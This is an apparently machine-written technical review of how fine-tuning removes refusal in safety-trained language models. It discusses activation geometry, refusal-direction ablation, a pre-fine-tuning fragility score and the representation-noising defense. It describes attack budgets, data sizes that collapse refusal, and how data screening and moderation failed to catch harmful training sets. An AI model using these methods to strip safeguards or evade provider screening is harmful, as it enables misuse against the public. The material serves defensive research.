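# Representation-level defenses against fine-tuning attacks as tests of the separability account

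## Harmful fine-tuning, activation geometry and the separability account

Companies train their chat models to refuse some requests. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 normally declines to give instructions for robbing a bank. Further training can remove this behavior. In a *harmful fine-tuning attack*, an attacker trains a safety-trained model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers so that it stops refusing.

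Some researchers suspect that the way a model internally arranges harmful and harmless requests determines how easily fine-tuning removes refusal. Several research groups have built defenses that rearrange a model's internal activity before an attacker starts training. Besides their practical use, defenses that change the arrangement of harmful and harmless requests also test this idea.

### How training produces refusal and removes it

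Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a smaller, more selective dataset. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names two methods as the most common for making models safe. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with the answers the developer wants, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) adds constitutional AI, which works from written principles, and methods that optimize directly on preferences between answers. All of these methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it is likely to refuse harmful requests.

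Nothing locks those weights. Whoever fine-tunes the model again runs the same kind of procedure on other data. Given $m$ examples, each with an input $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, fine-tuning looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

The sum rewards the model for giving the target answers. It contains no term for keeping earlier refusals.

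Qi and colleagues measured how little data this takes. They fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, for five passes over the data, and then gave them 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5. With ten examples, the rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of under 20 cents, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. With fifty examples, Llama's rate reached about 80%. Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) attacked six open models from four families with 100 harmful examples each, and refusal fell from above 90% to 6% or less. They used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank additions to the weights without changing the original weights.

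*Benign fine-tuning*, further training on harmless data, can also weaken refusal, though usually less. Qi and colleagues found that one pass over Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Three years later, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, producing 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, while math word problems and medical questions usually had little effect. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart,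 which is a reason to distrust any comparison of models or defenses based on a single run.

### Who controls the training run

What a defender can do depends on who runs the fine-tuning. A developer may publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, and then anyone can download the model and train it on their own hardware. Or the developer keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service: the customer uploads data, the provider does the training, and the customer gets access to the result. (A survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, lists two further routes, slipping bad samples into somebody else's training data and publishing a tampered LoRA adapter for others to install.)

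A service provider can screen the training data, mix in its own examples, restrict which weights the training may change, and test the model before handing it over, but each of these safeguards can fail. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful instructions through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged 17. Their GPT-4 grader flagged all 100 but missed a different set of ten examples that contained no toxic content, and training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones reduced the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still well above the model's original rate. The provider also has to let ordinary customers adapt the model, and their harmless data may unintentionally weaken refusal.

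Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer intervene, so any protection must already be in the weights. The attacker chooses the data, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the number of training steps, and can try again after a failure. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this harder setting. Under its definition, an attack succeeds once a safety metric $g$, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers, exceeds a threshold $\phi$ set by the defender. A defense is viable if crossing $\phi$ takes more training than the attacker can carry out.

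Resistance is therefore relative to an *attack budget*, which is how much training the attacker does, in examples, steps and learning rate. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is hard to interpret without a stated budget. Rosati and colleagues add three conditions: the defended model should still perform well on ordinary tasks, the protection should extend to harmful examples that the defender did not train on, and the model should still learn harmless tasks about as fast as before. The last condition rules out the trivial solution of making the model unable to learn anything, including how to comply with harmful requests.

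### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

Refusal rates show that a model has changed but not what changed inside it. The model may no longer represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent the difference and refuse less anyway. Finding out which requires examining the model's internal states.

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of *layers*. An *activation* is the vector, often several thousand numbers long, that the model computes for a token at a given layer. Each layer calculates an update and adds it to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The last token's activation can carry information about the whole prompt, so most studies use that one. Each prompt then corresponds to a point in a high-dimensional space, and *geometry* refers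 to how the points for harmful and harmless prompts lie relative to each other.

The simplest tool for studying this is the *linear probe*, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A researcher collects activations $\mathbf{x}$ for prompts labeled harmful or harmless and fits a classifier that computes a score $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b$ for each prompt. Prompts that score above some threshold count as harmful. If the classifier also works on prompts it was not fitted to, the harmful and harmless points lie largely on opposite sides of a flat boundary. *Separability* is how well a linear probe can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by their activations.

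Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used something even simpler than a fitted classifier. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

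This difference between means is the *refusal direction*, which some papers call the refusal feature. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction. The researchers kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

Removing a direction is called *direction ablation*. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the operation replaces every activation $\mathbf{x}$ by

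$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}).$$

The bracket measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ extends along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and the formula subtracts that much. In two dimensions, ablating the horizontal direction from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues applied this ablation at all layers and token positions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before ablation and far fewer afterward. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations increased refusal. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

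These experiments intervene on the activation, so unlike a probe, they can show that refusal depends on this part of it, at least in the models tested. It is less clear whether refusal depends on only one direction. *Minionese* (2026), reviewing later work, describes evidence for cones of directions that can each control refusal, and for a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different categories of refusal.

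### Separation is not the same as use

To compare separation across layers or models, researchers need a number. *Cohen's d* starts from a single score per prompt, such as a probe's output or the activation's extent along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and expresses the gap between the group means in units of the spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{harmful}}^2 + s_{\text{harmless}}^2}{2}}.$$

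Here $m$ is a group's mean score and $s$ is its standard deviation. The second formula assumes groups of equal size. The gap between means is divided by the spread because a gap of 3 is large if scores vary by 1 within each group but negligible if they vary by 30.

The other common measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, one measure gives the other. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive

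$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random draws, and the difference between two independent draws varies more than either does alone.

Suppose that harmful prompts score 3 on average and harmless ones 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then $d = 3$, and AUROC is $\Phi(2.12)$, or about 0.98. A threshold halfway between the means, at 1.5, catches 93% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 7% of harmless ones. Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers every score by 2 and the threshold stays at 1.5.

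| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmful prompts | 3 | 1 |
| Mean score, harmless prompts | 0 | −2 |
| Cohen's d | 3 | 3 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harmful prompts above 1.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Harmless prompts above 1.5 | 7% | 0.02% |

Both measures of separation are unchanged because they depend only on the groups' relative positions. But the old threshold now misses more than two thirds of the harmful prompts. A new threshold at −0.5 would catch 93% again, so the information needed to detect them is still there and only the threshold is out of date. The example is invented, but Lee and colleagues found shifts of this kind in models they had attacked.

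The single threshold in the example stands for whatever the later layers of a real model do to turn a representation of harm into a refusal. That process may fail for reasons other than being out of date, and it may never have relied on the feature the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold information that no later computation uses, such as remnants of earlier processing. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) passes on a related warning that a more complex probe may find features the network does not use. A high AUROC shows that an outside observer can separate the prompts, but finding out whether the model uses that separation requires an intervention, as Arditi and colleagues performed.

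### The predictive claim and the causal claim

The *separability account* is the view that the arrangement of harmful and harmless prompts in activation space governs how easily fine-tuning removes refusal. It draws partly on *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which reports that safety training gathers safe and unsafe prompts into separate clusters, and that better training methods push the clusters further apart. It also draws on the reasoning behind Rosati and colleagues' defense. They interpret earlier probing and ablation studies as showing that ordinary safety training only suppresses or bypasses harmful representations, so an attacker has little to rebuild. If the defender instead removes the harmful information from those representations, the attacker has to teach it to the model again.

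These two starting points do not obviously support the same geometry. The first associates good safety training with well-separated clusters, while the second concerns what information the harmful cluster contains. So the account is a family of hypotheses, and it has a weaker and a stronger form.

The *predictive claim* is that geometry measured before fine-tuning forecasts how much refusal a model will lose. *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a score for this purpose, the Geometric Fragility Score. To test the claim, one measures a set of models, attacks them all with the same budget, and checks whether the forecast ranks them correctly. Because this test does not require altering the geometry, a correct ranking would not show that geometry affects how much refusal a model loses. More thorough safety training might produce both a distinctive arrangement of activations and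 durable refusals, in which case the arrangement would forecast the durability without contributing to it.

The *causal claim* is that changing the geometry changes how easily a model loses refusal. It is the stronger claim and the one a defender needs, and three expectations follow from it:

- A defense that changes the relevant geometry should change the model's resistance, compared with the undefended model at the same attack budget.
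- The added resistance should last as long as the changed geometry lasts, including under longer training or a higher learning rate.
- Refusal should fail when the geometry fails, and not long before or after.

Each of these could turn out wrong. A defense might change the activations substantially without making the model more resistant. A model might stay resistant after its activations have drifted back to their old arrangement. Or refusal might collapse while harmful and harmless prompts remain as far apart as before, as in the table above. That last result would be strong evidence against a version of the account that measures geometry by $d$ or AUROC alone. It would be weaker evidence against a version that includes the position of the clusters relative to whatever reads them, so a fair test has to specify the layer, token and measure in advance.

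A successful defense is weaker evidence for the causal claim than it appears, because defenders change activations by training the weights, which also changes other things. For example, the method of Rosati and colleagues pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise, but it also directly trains the model to be worse at predicting harmful answers. Either could cause the resistance. A defense might also shrink the gradients, which determine how training updates the weights, so that an attack at a given learning rate progresses slowly regardless of the activations. Some defenses may also appear to work only because the attacker stopped early.

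Better evidence would come from comparing a defense with the same training minus the part that targets activations, checking that the defended model still learns harmless tasks at normal speed, and measuring the geometry repeatedly during an attack. If geometry and refusal break down together, some doubt remains about whether refusal depended on the geometry, because the attack changes the weights that produce both. The order in which they fail is more informative. If refusal fails while the defended geometry is intact, that geometry was not what maintained refusal.

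## A fragility score computed before fine-tuning: Skin-Deep

Skin-Deep, a paper from June 2026, states the predictive claim most clearly. It starts from the problem that a refusal test only describes a model as it is now. Two models may both refuse nearly every harmful request, yet one may lose that behavior after much less training. The paper's Geometric Fragility Score is meant to distinguish such models before any fine-tuning, using only their activations. Each model gets one number, and a higher number should mean that refusal is easier to remove.

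### From activations to a score

The calculation compares a model's *base checkpoint*, taken after pretraining on text, with its *aligned checkpoint*, the finished chat model that refuses harmful requests. The researchers run the same harmful and harmless prompts through both and collect the activations at each layer. They then look for a direction along which activations vary a lot in the aligned model but little in the base model, since training after pretraining probably produced that variation.

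They find it with contrastive PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, which is often uninteresting. *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019) gives the example of medical patients, whose variation includes demographic differences unrelated to their disease. Healthy people differ in the same ways, so comparing the patients with them helps isolate the variation related to the disease. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), which introduced the method, calls the patients the target dataset and the healthy people the background dataset. In Skin-Deep, the target is the aligned model's activations and the background is the base model's.

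If $C_{\text{aligned}}$ and $C_{\text{base}}$ are the covariance matrices of the activations at some layer, contrastive PCA chooses the vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 that maximizes

$$\mathbf{v}^\top \left(C_{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{v}.$$

This is the aligned model's variance along $\mathbf{v}$ minus $\alpha$ times the base model's. A larger $\alpha$ gives the base model's variance more weight, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary PCA. Suppose the aligned model's activations have a variance of 9 horizontally and 4 vertically, and the base model's have 8 and 1. Ordinary PCA gives the horizontal direction, because 9 is more than 4. With $\alpha = 1$, the differences are 9 − 8 = 1 horizontally and 4 − 1 = 3 vertically, so contrastive PCA gives the vertical direction.

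Nothing in this step depends on which prompts are harmful. The labels come in afterward, when the researchers measure $d_\ell$, the Cohen's d between harmful and harmless prompts along the chosen direction $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. They also compute $c_\ell$, the absolute cosine between $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ and the refusal direction at that layer. It is 1 if the two directions lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a model with $L$ layers, the score is

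$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,(1 - c_\ell).$$

A layer adds a lot to the score if it is late in the model, separates the prompts strongly, and does so along a direction far from the refusal direction. Take a model with only two layers. Their depth weights are 0.5 and 1. Let the separations be 2 and 3, and the cosines 0.2 and 0.5. Then

$$\text{GFS} = 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.8 \;+\; 1 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3.$$

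If the cosine at the last layer rises to 0.9, that layer contributes 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the score drops to 1.1. Harmful and harmless prompts are exactly as far apart as before. The score has more than halved because the separation now lies close to the refusal direction. (The published scores run from 0.16 to 2.33. Plain sums over several dozen layers would probably be much larger, so these look like averages, which would also keep deeper models from scoring higher merely because they have more layers.)

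The score also rises with separation. Doubling both separations in the example doubles it to 4.6, so a model that distinguishes harmful requests more sharply counts as more fragile unless the extra separation lies along the refusal direction. This fits poorly with the finding that better safety training pushes the clusters further apart. It also contrasts with a result from *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studied guard models, the classifiers that screen prompts for harm. When fine-tuning reduced the distance between harmful and benign inputs in the guard model WildGuard from 11.03 to 7.94, its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. Both results can be true, since the fragility score compares different models and the WildGuard result compares one model before and after fine-tuning, but more separation does not consistently mean more safety across this literature.

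Skin-Deep suggests that a small update may have trouble completely erasing refusal that lies near the refusal direction, but presents this as an interpretation rather than a proven result. Refusal-feature adversarial training, a defense that teaches models to refuse even when the refusal direction is ablated, is motivated by nearly the opposite concern, that refusal concentrated in one direction is easy to remove.

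### Separation, ablation and the ranking of models

The researchers worked with 21 instruction-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and used 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They ranked 16 of the models by score, ablated directions in six, and fine-tuned seven on harmless examples.

All the models separated the prompts well. The researchers reported the layer with the largest separation, so chance could have inflated their figures. To test this, they fitted the direction on half of the prompts and measured $d$ on the other half, 50 times per model. The held-out values were 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.97 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.88 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. If the scores are normally distributed, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. Of the 14 models they checked, Qwen-2.5-3B had the lowest $d$, at 1.69, or an AUROC of about 0.88. On average, the held-out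 value was only 0.07 below the fitted one, so chance does not explain the separation.

Strong separation is so common, though, that it reveals little about any particular model. Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to eight aligned chat models, and all eight reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. Lee and colleagues, who wrote Skin-Deep, found in their later study of attacked models that base models with no safety training separate the prompts almost as well as their aligned versions do. A useful fragility score therefore needs something besides raw separation, and in Skin-Deep only the depth weight and the cosine can provide it.

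To see whether the directions matter for behavior, the researchers removed them one at a time while the model answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. In four of the six models, removing at least one direction clearly reduced refusal:

| Model | Refusal before | After removing the top ordinary PCA direction | After removing the top contrastive PCA direction | After removing the refusal direction |
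|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | **2%** | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 86% | **68%** |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | **8%** | **9%** | **13%** |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 17% | 11% | **6%** |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 92% |

Bold marks drops whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original one. Removing a random direction changed refusal by at most three percentage points. On Llama, removing the fourth ordinary PCA direction raised refusal from 14% to 32%, which suggests that ablation does not simply break the model.

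These results support the modest conclusion that the space separating the prompts usually contains a direction that affects refusal. They give less support to the score, because its separation term comes from the top contrastive PCA direction, and removing that direction clearly reduced refusal in only one of six models. Some of the baselines are also strange. Llama-3.1-8B refused 14% of these requests, whereas Lee and colleagues measured refusal rates of 92% to 96% for the same model on AdvBench. The prompt format or the method of counting refusals may explain the difference.

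Prompt format affects the geometry. Skin-Deep's 16-model ranking uses raw prompts, without the chat template, the set of markers that normally surrounds a user's message. With the template, Llama's peak separation rises from 2.44 to 7.32, while that of Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B, the highest-scoring model in the ranking, falls from 3.65 to 2.78. Adding the template therefore reverses which of the two models separates prompts more strongly, even though their weights are the same.

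Four of the 16 models had received their preference training only through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and those four took the top four places in the ranking. A random order would produce this only once in 1,820 tries. Skin-Deep treats the pattern as a hypothesis about training methods because the group is small. Testing whether the score detects fragility in these models, or just some other trace of DPO, requires fine-tuning them.

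### What happened when the models were fine-tuned

The researchers trained seven models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless examples, then measured harmful compliance, the share of 50 held-out harmful prompts that a model answered. The models are listed below from highest to lowest score.

| Model | Score | Peak separation | Compliance before | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
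| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 3.93 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 3.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 3.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 2.44 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 2.72 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 2.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
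| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 3.38 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

After fine-tuning on 200 examples, the largest number tested, six models complied with every harmful prompt. Gemma-2-9B complied with 68% on average over three runs, with a range of 48% to 80%. The paper's main evidence for the score is that Gemma-2-9B, the only model that still refused some requests, had the lowest score before fine-tuning.

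Gemma scores low despite a peak separation of 3.38, the second highest of the seven models. It stands out for its high cosine, which averages 0.33 across its layers, compared with 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.16 for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. With Llama's average cosine, Gemma would score roughly 1.65, slightly above Llama. The result may therefore support a geometric account of fragility based on the direction of the separation, but it does not support a version of the separability account that counts only how far apart the prompts lie.

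### How much one resistant model can show

Two of the seven models, Llama and Mistral, already answered many harmful prompts before fine-tuning, so they had less refusal to lose. Among the five that were safe at the start, the single exception would have the lowest score one time in five even if the score were unrelated to resistance, so this is very weak evidence. Predicting the complete order of the five would be much stronger evidence, because a random guess would be right only once in 120 tries.

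The experiment cannot test the full ranking because the outcome is saturated. Tulu scored 2.285 and Qwen-2.5-3B scored 1.468, but both ended at 1.00, so any difference in fragility between them no longer shows.

The paper describes Gemma as retaining refusal, but Gemma complied with every prompt after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 harmless training examples, and began refusing some again only at 200. Had the researchers stopped at 150, Gemma would have looked like the other models. It is unclear why more harmless training would bring refusals back. A model that loses all its refusals after ten examples is also not resistant in the sense that matters to a defender.

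The column for five examples is arguably a better test, since the five initially safe models had not yet all collapsed. Tulu, which has the highest score, complied with 80% of the prompts and the other four with 4% or less, which fits the score. But those four differ by at most two prompts out of 50, so the evidence again comes from one unusual model. Tulu is also built on the same pretrained model as Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 30% to 100% after the same five examples. Perhaps small amounts of data easily change models from that base, regardless of their activations.

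A similar worry applies to Gemma. It differs from the other models in architecture, pretraining data and safety training, and anything that makes it unusual would have "predicted" its result as well as the cosine did. The ablations do not help much here. If Gemma resists because its refusal lies near the refusal direction, removing that direction should hurt, yet refusal only fell from 96% to 92%. The authors set this case aside because Gemma starts near the ceiling. A ceiling makes it hard to see refusal rise, though, and leaves plenty of room to see it fall. One possible reading is that Gemma has several redundant ways of producing a refusal. That could explain some resistance to fine-tuning, but it would be a different explanation from the one behind the score. (The researchers may also have removed a poor choice of direction, since they used the layer where separation peaked.)

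The most informative additional test would be to fine-tune models that score lower than Gemma, which ranks thirteenth of the 16. Two candidates are Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 0.160, and Yi-1.5-9B, which scored 0.962. Neither was among the seven models that were fine-tuned. If the score is right, both should lose refusal more slowly, provided they were safe to begin with. Lee and colleagues later attacked Yi with 100 harmful examples, and its refusal rate fell from above 90% to zero. This is only weak evidence against the score, because the attack used harmful data and all of their other models collapsed too.

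The comparison would be easier if fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,600 Alpaca examples, far more than Skin-Deep's 200, yet their outcomes varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B ended at 34% to 59% harmful compliance, Qwen3-8B at about 25% and Gemma-3-12B at 18% to 24%. Skin-Deep's fine-tuning recipe must therefore be unusually destructive for its size. After training on ten harmless examples, Gemma-2-9B began its answers to harmful requests with "Sure, here is", the phrase AdvBench supplies as a target for attackers. The training may have taught the models a compliant way to start an answer, which would help explain why refusal collapsed so fast in all of them.

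### Fragility also depends on the data

Even a well-tested score of this kind would be limited, because it assigns one number to a model while the damage depends on what the model trains on. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and OLMo-2-13B complied with 19% to 29%. After training on math word problems, Llama complied with 0.3% and OLMo with 24% to 36%. The order of the two models reverses, so no single fragility ranking can be right for both datasets.

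*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a score for the data instead. Its Overlap Score measures how much of a fine-tuning update lies along weight directions that the model's safe behavior is especially sensitive to. In full fine-tuning, the score distinguished dangerous datasets from safer ones. A provider deciding whether to run a customer's job would probably want information about both the model and the data.

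*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival view of where the fragility lies. It studies the model's weights, using the Fisher information to estimate how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of a refusal. Safety training reduced this sensitivity by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised aligned models' rate of harmful answers from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. In the last layer, sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science questions.

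Guo and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model still built up a signal for refusing, but a stronger signal for complying outweighed it. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the step from recognizing harm to producing a refusal, but leaves the recognition mostly intact. On that view, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts is a poor guide to fragility. The Geometric Fragility Score gives more weight to late layers, where Guo and colleagues locate the damage, but it measures how the prompts are arranged there, not how easily training can change the model's response to them.

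### The case for using it anyway

Skin-Deep claims a link between its score and resistance only for the models it fine-tuned, mainly the initially safe ones, and says that forecasting needs validation on a larger held-out set. All its prompts are in English. It does not test models of 70 billion parameters or more, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The score also depends on the choice of depth weight. When all layers were weighted equally, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.69 across eight models.

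Skin-Deep recommends the score as a complement to refusal tests, which is reasonable. Before fine-tuning, Tulu and Qwen-2.5-3B both complied with 4% of harmful prompts, so a refusal test could not distinguish them. After fine-tuning on five examples, Tulu complied with 80% and Qwen with 2%. Tulu's fragility score, computed beforehand, was well above Qwen's. A developer could use the score to decide which models to test more thoroughly, and a false alarm would only lead to some extra testing. Computing it takes a few passes over a set of prompts, with no training and no answers to grade, but it requires the base checkpoint, which outsiders may not have.

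The main alternative to the score is to fine-tune the model and test it. Cao and colleagues did this with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in about half an hour on one GPU, including the time to generate its answers. That is little compute for a developer about to release a model, and it measures the loss of refusal directly on whatever data the developer is worried about. The score would be more useful for screening many models or for checking repeatedly during safety training, where the time spent fine-tuning every checkpoint would add up.

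## Representation noising: the method and its first results

Skin-Deep could test only the predictive claim. Representation noising (RepNoise) bears on the causal claim because it changes a model's activations before an attack. In *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that its activations on harmful text resembled random noise, then attacked it and checked whether it still became harmful. Later attacks defeated the defense, but these first experiments are still useful because the researchers also examined what had changed inside the model.

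### Three terms in one loss

The defender needs pairs of texts that share a harmful question. One text in each pair contains a compliant answer and the other a refusal. Rosati and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 types of harm, and had Llama-2-7b-chat write the refusals. They then trained the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + a\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - b\,\log \ell_{\text{harm}},$$

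where $a$ and $b$ set the weight of the last two terms.

The *stability* term is the ordinary prediction loss on the harmless texts. It keeps the model fluent and keeps it refusing.

The *ascent* term has a minus sign, so training raises $\ell_{\text{harm}}$, the model's loss when it predicts the compliant answers. This loss can become large enough to outweigh the other terms, so the researchers take its logarithm, which makes a rise from 2 to 4 count as much as a rise from 4 to 8. They also compute the loss at every layer by applying the model's output head, which normally converts the last layer's activations into token probabilities, to each layer's activations. Harmful answers should then be hard to predict from the middle layers as well as from the last one.

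The *noise* term compares activations on harmful text with random vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution. It uses a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its simplest form is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}') + \mathbb{E}\,k(\mathbf{n},\mathbf{n}') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{n}).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ are activations on harmful text, $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{n}'$ are noise vectors, and $k$ is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The distance is large if the activations resemble each other more than they resemble the noise, and it is zero if the two groups have the same distribution. RepNoise applies this distance separately at each layer, to the update the layer is about to add to the residual stream, because after the addition neighboring layers are too similar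 for the method to work well.

The ascent and noise terms both skip the question, which the two texts in a pair share, because the model still has to understand a harmful question in order to refuse it. RepNoise therefore targets activations on harmful answers, whereas the separability account is about harmful and harmless prompts.

The loss also has no term that pulls harmful activations toward harmless ones. Suppose the defense works perfectly and the harmful activations become Gaussian noise centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If harmless activations have the same spread and are centered 3 units away in some direction, then Cohen's d is 3 and AUROC is 0.98. An observer could no longer tell from the activations which harmful text the model was processing, but could still easily tell that the text was harmful.

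The paper's main equation uses $\alpha$ for the weight on noise and $\beta$ for the weight on ascent, but its pseudocode reverses them, and its appendices use both conventions. The most resistant model used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, so it is hard to say whether noise or ascent had a thousand times less weight than the other.

### The argument from information

The reasoning behind RepNoise uses *mutual information*, written $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It is zero if the two are independent. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the model's activations on it and $Y$ the model's output. The argument then runs as follows:

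1. Fine-tuning moves the model from its released weights to weights that produce harmful answers. A 2019 model of transfer learning by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto gives the probability of completing this move. The probability is lower if the released model has a much higher loss on the harmful data, and if the paths between the two sets of weights are difficult.
2. Gradient ascent raises the starting loss. But it may only break the link between the activations and the output, so that the harmful representations survive inside the model.
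3. The output depends on the text only through the activations, so it cannot carry more information about the text than they do: $I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$. Reducing $I(X;Z)$ therefore limits everything that comes later in the model.
4. If every harmful text gave rise to the same Gaussian distribution of activations, $I(X;Z)$ would be zero. Hence the noise term.

Rosati and colleagues state as a theorem that an attacker is least likely to succeed when starting from the released weights with the lowest $I(X;Z)$ on harmful data.

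The main limit of this argument is that $Z$ depends on the weights. The theorem is about the information in the activations at release, but the attacker then changes the weights, which changes the activations. The attacker's dataset also supplies the harmful answers that the model is supposed to have lost. Low information at the start does not by itself limit how quickly training can restore it. The transfer-learning model is meant to fill this gap, but the proof uses a simplified version that omits the randomness of training and a term describing how gradients spread out along the path. The authors acknowledge that the gradient term might matter a great deal.

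The implementation also does less than the fourth step requires. A language model always produces the same activations for a given text. MMD compares the whole pool of harmful activations with a pool of noise, so the harmful pool can look Gaussian even if each text still has its own distinct activations.

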